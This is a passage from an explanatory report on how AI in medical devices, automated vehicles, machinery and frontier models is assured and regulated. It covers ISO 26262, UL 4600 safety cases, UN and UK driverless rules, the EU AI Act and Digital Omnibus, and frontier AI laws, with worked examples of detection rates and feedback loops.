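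Generative AI complicates change plans further, because a device may depend on a foundation model that another company controls. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from records in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before release. Change plans are one option, but a manufacturer can't describe a specific change that its supplier hasn't announced. It would probably need a contract that lets it keep using the old version of the model until it has tested the new one.

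The FDA also suggests more checks after release, including regular benchmark tests and clinicians' review of sampled outputs. These could detect a problem that the original tests missed, but only after patients have been exposed to it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA Law Blog points out that the FDA has offered to accept some uncertainty before approval in exchange for later data, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

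The paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington warns that formal policy may take months or years. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Meanwhile, other countries may adopt change plans for conventional AI devices. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published shared principles for these plans in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The EU AI Act also provides for changes that a developer determines in advance.

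## Automated vehicles: a standard for safety cases

Carmakers assure conventional electronics with ISO 26262, an automotive standard based on IEC 61508. In 2020, the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL 4600 consists mainly of requirements for the safety case, and regulators have since begun to require safety cases.

### Why removing the driver raises the tier

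ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A up to D. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity (up to 3):** how badly the event could injure people
- **Exposure (up to 4):** how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen
- **Controllability (up to 3):** how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm

The standard combines the ratings in a table, which gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

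Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian on a city street. Severity is 3 and exposure is 4. If the system only assists an attentive driver, who would normally brake in time, controllability might be 2, and the total of 9 gives ASIL C. In a driverless taxi with identical detection software, nobody can brake, so controllability is 3 and the tier rises to ASIL D.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 grades software techniques by ASIL, much as IEC 61508 grades them by SIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the options for handling errors as an example. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, and a dash means no recommendation.

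| Technique | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | R | R | R | R |
| Graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions) | R | R | HR | HR |
| Independent parallel redundancy | – | – | R | HR |
| Correcting codes for data | R | R | R | R |

### How much of ISO 26262 applied to machine learning

Salay and colleagues went through all 75 software techniques in the first edition, from 2011, to see which a developer could apply to a trained model. They assumed that conventional code would connect the components, and reported results for the 34 techniques that apply to individual components. These fell into three groups:

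- **Directly applicable:** Most of these ignore how the component works inside, such as tests at the boundary values of an input.
- **Applicable after adaptation:** Reviewers can't walk through a neural network line by line, for example, but might examine it in some other way.
- **Not applicable:** A rule against using one variable name for two purposes means nothing for a network's weights.

About 40% of the techniques were in the last group, whether or not the standard recommended them strongly. Many of the highly recommended techniques carried over directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard was least helpful for systems that could cause the most harm.

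ISO 26262 also assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component should do. Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. They suggested partial ones, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which could filter out some false detections. They also advised against *end-to-end* systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, because reviewers could no longer examine the system component by component. Tesla and Wayve have since built driving systems that are largely end-to-end.

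These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A second edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2018. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapted each requirement in Part 6 to supervised learning and proposed new ones to fill gaps. In December 2024 ISO published its own supplement on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit the effect of errors, testing, and monitoring in operation. Developers use the results as evidence in an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full standard.

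### What UL 4600 standardises

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to a meeting at Underwriters Laboratories the following month. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

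A developer may choose any sensors, software and test methods, but has to explain in a prescribed way why the vehicle is safe. Lee and Ihm (2021) explain in *Evaluation Standard for Safety of Autonomous Cars* that this is because autonomous vehicles combine so many technologies in so many ways, and change so quickly, that a standard could not realistically list the right technical tests for all of them.

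UL 4600 contains hundreds of pages of numbered clauses. Each clause is a requirement followed by *prompts*, which are points for the developer to consider. The prompts range from rare events, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or a fire in a tunnel, to ordinary neglect, such as relying on a car wash to keep the cameras clean. The lists are not exhaustive, and developers should add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

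UL 4600 has no tiers of its own, and its clauses apply to the vehicle as a whole. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, note that it sets no quantitative requirements linked to SILs. Most developers are likely to use ISO 26262 alongside it, so a braking controller would still have an ASIL.

### Four grades of prompt

Lee and Ihm describe the grades as follows:

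| Grade | What the developer should do | Permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Follow the wording exactly | None |
| Required | Follow the wording exactly | If the nature of the item makes this impossible, the developer may change the requirement and has to explain why |
| Highly recommended | Follow the prompt where possible | The developer may omit it in some cases |
| Recommended | Follow the prompt if it would help | The developer may omit it freely |

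The name "required" is slightly misleading because these prompts, unlike mandatory ones, have an exception. The exception is narrow, and a developer can't use it simply because another method would be cheaper or just as good. The two lower grades are advisory.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a highly recommended prompt on adding up the risks across the whole vehicle. Adding them up guards against a safety case in which each of 200 risks looks acceptable alone but the total does not.

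### A perception requirement, step by step

One clause in the 2019 voting draft covers the claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer had to support this claim with at least the false negative rate, which measures how often the vehicle misses objects, and the false positive rate, which measures how often it detects objects that aren't there. The developer could add "other relevant metrics".

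For an invented driverless taxi, the work might go like this:

1. **Define the operating domain.** The taxi drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow.
2. **State the claim.** It detects pedestrians early enough to stop.
3. **Make the argument.** At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the taxi needs about 26 metres to stop. It has a camera system and a lidar (a laser scanner), and at least one of them should detect a pedestrian at 40 metres. The argument assumes that they fail independently.
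4. **Supply the evidence.** In tests, each system misses 1 in 100 pedestrians at 40 metres. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. The taxi also brakes for a nonexistent object once in 5,000 kilometres, which matters because a car behind might hit it.
5. **Check conformity.** An assessor confirms that the case contains both rates, that the tests covered the whole operating domain, including night, and that the results support the claim.

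The developer must include the false negative rate, but UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable one. The developer chooses a figure, such as 1 in 10,000, and has to defend it. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk *as defined by the safety case*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this gives considerable latitude to whoever writes the case.

### Who assesses the safety case

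UL 4600 requires two kinds of check. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that experts within the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer, then mainly audits the case for completeness and traceability.

This division leaves the hardest judgement to the least independent people. For the taxi, the assessor would check that the developer had provided evidence that the camera and lidar fail independently, but the development team's own experts would decide whether that evidence was convincing. IEC 61508, by contrast, calls for an independent organisation at SIL 4. Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside assessor, but UL 4600 doesn't require one.

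These descriptions date from 2020 and 2021. UL reports that the second edition, published in March 2022, revised the sections on external and independent assessment and on self-audit and self-assessment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists the third edition, ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

A successful assessment produces no certificate. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the requirements without revealing the contents of the case, and the developer does not have to publish the report. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

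*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes the preface to the draft standard: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." The third edition describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case. A vehicle with a thorough, well-organised safety case could therefore still be dangerous if the case relies on a false assumption that neither the developer nor the assessor questioned.

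### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 partly addresses this problem by requiring *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can reveal when a claim or assumption in the safety case has become false. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes these indicators from evidence. Developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas an indicator has a threshold, and crossing it suggests that the claim might be wrong.

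*Lagging* indicators directly measure harm or near-harm, such as collisions, near misses and broken traffic rules. *Leading* indicators measure problems that could cause harm later, such as sensor faults and missed detections. Koopman (2021) also gives examples from outside the driving software, including the rate of defects in maintenance and inspection.

Leading indicators matter most for a new fleet, because a developer can't drive far enough before launch to demonstrate a very low death rate. Wagner and Carlan of Edge Case Research, which helped to develop UL 4600, accept that confidence in the indicators will be low at first and should rise as the fleet gathers data. They propose launching based on a combination of testing, careful engineering, safety culture and feedback from the road. They also warn against setting low standards at launch in the expectation that later updates will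 fix the bugs.

An indicator is useful only if someone can explain which claim it tests. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, found in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that published examples often leave this connection implicit. They propose stating it in the safety argument and adding *meta-indicators* to monitor whether the indicators themselves perform as expected.

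### A release that makes detection look better

Suppose the taxi's developer retrains the camera model. To save time, it labels the new training images automatically, using the lidar's detections. In tests, the camera now misses 8 in 1,000 pedestrians at 40 metres instead of 10. The lidar is unchanged. If the camera and lidar fail independently, the rate at which both miss the same pedestrian should fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,500.

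But the lidar tends to miss people in dark coats, which reflect little laser light. These people had no labels in the new images, so the camera model learned to ignore some of them too. It now misses 10% of the pedestrians that the lidar misses. The true rate of joint misses is

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. This is ten times worse than before, although the camera's own score improved.

The developer could have found the problem before release by testing both systems on the same pedestrians, with labels made by people. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of this kind in their design for detecting obstacles in front of freight trains. The train treats an obstacle as present as soon as either of two detection channels reports one, and Gleirscher and colleagues prefer that one of the channels use no AI.

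If the developer missed the problem, an indicator could still reveal it. When either system first detects a pedestrian at less than 40 metres, software checks the recording to see whether the person had been visible earlier. If so, the developer counts it as a late detection. Under the original assumption, 50,000 pedestrians should produce about 5 late detections. The developer sets the alarm at 12, which chance alone would reach in only about one in 180 groups of that size.

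Ten taxis that each pass 500 pedestrians a day would now produce 5 late detections a day and trigger the alarm in two or three days. Collisions would be a much slower signal. If 1 in 10,000 joint misses led to a collision, the fleet would have one about every five and a half years.

The alarm relies on a count of people whom the taxi detected late, so it can't account for anyone the taxi never detected.

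Wagner and Carlan recommend that a violation trigger a remedy, which may mean grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), also of Edge Case Research, list testing, operations, procedures and training data as places to look for it. In this case, the developer could return to the previous release, relabel the images and retrain the model.

UL 4600 also emphasises analysing how each change affects the safety case. Wagner and Carlan would partly automate this by linking each claim to the latest test results and design documents, so that changing a result or document flags the claims that depend on it. Such a tool would flag the camera's miss rate as soon as the model changed, but would flag the assumption of independence only if someone had linked that assumption to how the developer labels its training data.

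### The UN regulations

UL 4600 is voluntary, but governments have started to make safety cases compulsory. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation with similar content. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as EU members, Japan and the UK. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it isn't binding until governments put it into national law.

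Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* sets out the main requirements in the January draft:

- **A safety management system**, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, which is subject to audit
- **A safety case** of claims, arguments and evidence, showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk
- **Credible testing**, with evidence that simulations, track tests and road tests are valid
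- **Monitoring in service**, with reports to the authorities on critical and significant occurrences
- **Data recording** in each vehicle

The rules depend more on these elements than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. The developer must therefore produce a safety case but still chooses most of its contents. An approval authority must judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, much as a British nuclear inspector judges whether a safety case is adequate. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

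ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. That date probably doesn't apply to the UN Regulation, because countries normally have six months to object to a new one, so it would enter into force in early 2027.

The treatment of updates is less settled. A working document for the drafting group, dated 13 May 2026, still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates in general. It requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, to go back to the authority before releasing it. For the taxi, the outcome could depend on how the manufacturer classified the retrained camera model. A manufacturer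 that looked only at the improved miss rate might see no reason to seek a new approval.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. The government must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself, and must publish safety principles that aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

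A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for making sure each authorised vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving, including after an update. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The detailed procedures depend on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

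In the United States, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require a safety case for automated trucks that cross state lines. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600 and promotes it as a way to comply, says the manufacturer would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one without automation. That target is more definite than "free from unreasonable risk", but someone would still have to decide which conventional trucks and roads make a fair comparison.

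### An outside review of Cruise

Because UL 4600 lets developers keep their assessments private, the public often learns more from an investigation after an accident than from the assessments. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

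Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and published Exponent's findings in January 2024 with a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Exponent found that the robotaxi had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise had already recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

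Exponent was technically independent, but Cruise chose and paid it. Exponent also investigated one accident, a much narrower task than auditing a whole safety case. Even so, its finding reveals the assumption that pulling over after a crash reduces the danger, which an assessor could have questioned beforehand. The assumption is false if a person is under the car, so the software needed a reliable way to detect this.

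## EU law: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, and AI that influences decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview. Machines have their own safety law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended both laws in July 2026.

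### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems into roughly four tiers:

- **Prohibited:** The Act bans a short list of practices. Since 2 December 2026 the list has included systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
- **High-risk:** The *provider*, normally the company that sells the system under its own name, has to meet detailed requirements before sale.
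- **Transparency duties:** Providers of chatbots and image generators, for example, have to make clear that AI is involved.
- **Everything else:** The Act imposes almost no specific duties.

General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, but has to document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exception.

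The second reason is that the system is a *safety component* of a product, or is itself a product, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. The Omnibus redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A model that triggers emergency braking qualifies, while one that schedules battery charging for convenience normally would not. A provider can't avoid the definition by describing a dangerous component as a convenience, because the second test depends on what happens when the component fails.

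The AI Act has a single high-risk tier, so the same list of requirements applies to software that marks exams and to a controller that stops a lift. By contrast, IEC 61508 has four levels, with different techniques and assessors.

These requirements do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to **2 December 2027** for listed uses and from August 2027 to **2 August 2028** for products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. That is a fair description of the new dates, but less so of the new rules for machinery.

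If a provider has sold even one unit of a given type and model by those dates, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to avoid changing an old model, even when retraining would make it safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Binding goals and voluntary standards

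Providers of high-risk systems have to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging
- give users adequate instructions and make human oversight possible
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents

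All of these requirements are mandatory, but most only set goals. For instance, the Act doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes that, as a general benchmark, a system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a commonly used conventional system if that is more accurate. Other AI systems would also be used for comparison once their accuracy had been typical for a reasonable time. A provider whose system fell short would have to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks. Schnurr wrote for a think tank whose project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, but the benchmark isn't especially lenient. For example, a light curtain, which stops a machine when someone breaks a beam, hardly ever misses a person, so a camera model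 that replaced one would have to be very accurate.

*Harmonised standards* are meant to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*: authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but it is an accepted means of compliance, like DO-178C for aircraft software.

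These standards are late. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them, and its first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out only in October 2025. By the summer of 2026 neither law seems to have had a harmonised standard for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms this for machinery as of August. International documents such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and TR 5469 are available, but they don't give a presumption of conformity. Manufacturers must still assess risks while harmonised standards are missing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and keep up with the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability.

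In the meantime, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) have tried to turn the requirements into checks. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, they divided the duties into eleven requirements, matched each to specific checks, and illustrated the scheme with a high-risk system from the car industry. They distinguish *controls*, which examine procedures and safeguards, from *tests*, which measure behaviour. Five of the seven robustness checks are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, while all seven human oversight checks are controls. One of the oversight checks confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures how often operators notice that they need to.

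The scheme shows that an assessor can derive a usable list of checks from the Act. But the oversight and robustness checks have no pass marks, so two assessors could work through the same list and disagree about whether a system conforms. Buscemi and colleagues also accept that others could reasonably divide the requirements differently.

### When a provider may assess itself

Before a system is sold, someone must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check whether it meets the requirements. For some systems, the assessor must be a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the changes made by the Omnibus.

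| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment | The provider |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires |

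A biometrics provider can therefore avoid an outside assessment only by applying a complete standard or specification. Until one exists, it has to use a notified body. A provider of recruitment software assesses itself whether or not standards exist, and however it chooses to show conformity.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. When a product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the AI system.

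A notified body can examine the training data, ask for more evidence or tests, and in some cases access the model itself. It is technically and managerially independent in IEEE 1012's sense, but less independent financially, because the provider chooses and pays it. As a safeguard against shopping around, the provider has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another body.

The Omnibus also lists the types of AI for which a body can seek designation. AI systems that "learn from their environment" have their own code, so a body qualified to assess image recognition may need a separate designation to assess these systems.

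### A recruitment system

Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is high-risk because recruitment is a listed use and ranking individuals involves profiling.

The company might identify a risk that the model underrates people who took time off to raise children. It would check whether the training data contain enough such people, test how the model ranks them, and tell employers about any remaining weakness. It would also design the software so that a recruiter can see the full list and overrule the ranking.

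Accuracy is harder to establish. Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the company can't easily compare its model with human recruiters. For such tasks, Schnurr falls back on the standard that the system should be accurate enough not to cause risks to the people concerned. Assessors would have to judge this case by case.

The company then checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before sale, and the assessor can be someone who built the model. IEC 61508 calls for an independent person to do the assessment even at SIL 1.

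Authorities can investigate later and fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives the company a reason to assess itself honestly, but an authority first has to notice a problem, and a rejected applicant seldom knows why the software ranked them low. The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for recruitment and other listed uses if self-assessment proves inadequate.

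### The Omnibus and machinery

Before the Omnibus, a machine with a high-risk safety component would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, with one assessment covering both. Manufacturers objected to the overlap, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports intensive lobbying by Germany and by companies including Siemens and ASML. Parliament wanted to move every product law on the list to a purely sectoral system, but a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded no support for this among member states, and the final deal moved only machinery.

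The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but its requirements no longer apply directly to that AI. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The EU already takes a similar approach to cars and aircraft, which is why EASA is preparing its own AI rules.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for up to 18 months machines will fall under it without the added AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, call this period a limbo in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

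The postponement lengthened this gap, but the move to the Machinery Regulation did not itself create it, because the AI Act's duties for products now start on the same date in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to enable control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But those records are meant to demonstrate conformity to authorities, so the driver or a safety representative might still not see them.

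Ståhl and Romani also point out that standards cannot create protections that the law lacks. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may follow those written for the AI Act and get a presumption of conformity. But if the Commission leaves a requirement out of the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can ignore the matching part of the standard.

### A safety component in a warehouse truck

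A driverless warehouse truck might use a camera model that recognises people and triggers the brakes. Harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive assumed that engineers had programmed such functions in detail. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* explains that this made it almost impossible to show that a learned safety function complied.

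The Machinery Regulation allows such functions but requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as systems of this kind built into a machine. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but not these systems, even if they follow harmonised standards. The case for outside assessment is that the systems' behaviour depends on data, is difficult to inspect and may change after sale, and that the industry has little experience with it.

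Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, describe three routes:

- **Type examination:** The notified body examines a sample truck and its documents. The manufacturer then makes sure that every truck it produces matches the sample.
- **Full quality assurance:** The notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality management system.
- **Unit verification:** The notified body examines each individual truck.

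Whichever route the manufacturer takes, it has to explain why the model is good enough. Suppose the truck can stop in time unless the model misses the same person in five images in a row. As with the driverless taxi's camera and lidar, the manufacturer can't assume that these errors are independent, because someone kneeling behind a pallet may be hard to recognise in all five. Locherer and colleagues suggest counting such runs during operation, as a safety performance indicator. To count them, the truck would need a second sensor to detect the person the model missed.

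Locherer and colleagues recommend giving the notified body an assurance argument, essentially a safety case, with precise claims that an assessor can check separately. They report that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing AI, and cite a warning that too few bodies may be available.

### Does a fixed model count as "self-evolving"?

Neither law defines self-evolving behaviour. If the truck's model learns during operation, it clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a fixed model does.

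On a narrow reading, a fixed model doesn't evolve. Lawmakers could have written only "using machine learning". The AI Act also has a separate phrase for systems that "continue to learn" after sale, which suggests that EU lawmakers know how to distinguish them from other machine learning.

On a broad reading, the phrase covers any safety function created through training. The model's behaviour evolved from data, even if it stopped evolving before sale, and it is as hard to inspect as the behaviour of a model that keeps learning. Locherer and colleagues take roughly this view when they apply the rule to safety components that use machine learning, although they note that the term is undefined.

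The answer could determine whether the new AI requirements apply to the truck, as well as who assesses it. The Commission is adding these requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they cover only high-risk AI. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a truck with a fixed model might not need a notified body or have to meet the new requirements, though the ordinary rules on safe control systems would still apply. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* similarly describes the new arrangement for machinery as depending on how self-evolving systems are treated.

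The narrow reading fits the wording better, but under it the new requirements would apply to little, since few manufacturers are likely to sell safety components that learn in operation. That makes the broad reading somewhat more plausible after the Omnibus. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would go to a notified body.

The dispute matters less for a person detector sold separately. The Machinery Regulation lists person-detection devices in another category, whose manufacturers may assess conformity themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Without an AI standard, a camera model would probably need assessment by a notified body on either reading.

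### A model that updates every night

Under the AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The merged text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a modification that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

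Article 43(4) applies this to systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will remain compliant. The article doesn't mention release-updated models, but they can probably benefit in the same way, because the general definition already exempts changes that a provider planned in its first assessment.

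Suppose the recruitment software retrains every night on recruiters' latest decisions about whom to interview. The company can't describe each future version, because it doesn't know what the recruiters will decide. But it could describe the training method, the permitted inputs and the limits each version must stay within. If a version failed a test, the software would keep the previous one.

It is unclear whether this is specific enough. A statement that the model will "improve through use" shouldn't qualify, because it would exempt almost any change. Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system's performance as well as to the system itself, which suggests that the company needs measurable limits. But for recruitment software, the company itself writes the limits, decides whether they are adequate and judges whether each version meets them. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA authorises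 a medical device's change plan before the manufacturer can use it.

Article 15(4) adds a duty for systems that continue to learn. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, which the Act calls *feedback loops*. The recruitment software has such a loop because recruiters mostly interview people whom the model ranks highly, and the model then learns from those interviews.

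Suppose applicants come from two equally large and equally qualified groups, and by chance 52% of the first shortlist comes from group A. If each night's training raises the odds in favour of group A by 1%, its share will grow by at most a quarter of a percentage point per night, but will reach 75% after 100 nights.

A limit of 1 point on each night's change would never stop this. Testing how well the model predicts recruiters' choices wouldn't reveal it, and the model's score on that test could even rise, because recruiters choose from shortlists the model produced. The company would need evidence from outside the loop. It could have specialists rank a fixed set of applications without seeing the model's scores, then test every version on that set. It could also send recruiters a small random sample of all applicants.

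To notice the shift, the company also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. For characteristics such as ethnicity, the Omnibus allows providers to process this data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data would not be enough. They have to delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. A single audit can meet these conditions more easily than a nightly check.

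The truck comes under different rules. The Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect Article 15(4) of the AI Act in the Machinery Regulation, but does not require the same for Article 43(4). The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of the system's behaviour.

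Planned learning is therefore possible in principle, but the notified body still has to approve it. After a type examination, the certificate covers the truck that the body examined, and the manufacturer has to report changes that may affect its conformity. If a camera model retrained every night, the manufacturer might have to report a change every day, unless the body had approved limits for the learning itself. Full quality assurance would probably suit frequent updates better, because the body would assess the process that produces and tests each version, and the manufacturer would do most of the checking of individual versions.

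## Frontier AI: binding rules and voluntary commitments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model has no single use, so engineers can't rate the worst effect of its failure as they would for a braking system. Lawmakers mostly assign models to tiers by the amount of computing used in training, while companies mostly assign them by the capabilities found in tests.

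As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and a California statute bind frontier developers, and a New York statute will do so from 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, although the federal government reviews some models early under an officially voluntary framework. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

### Five sets of rules

| Rules | Trigger | Duty | Evidence | External check | Penalty |
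|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Model evaluations, including simulated attacks, and technical documentation | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
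| EU Code of Practice | The developer signs it | Write and follow a safety framework | The framework and a report on each model, sent to the Commission | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report critical safety incidents | A public report on each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
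| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Publish and follow a framework, file disclosures, report incidents | The framework, reports and filings | None required, but a state regulator can write rules | Up to $1 million per violation |
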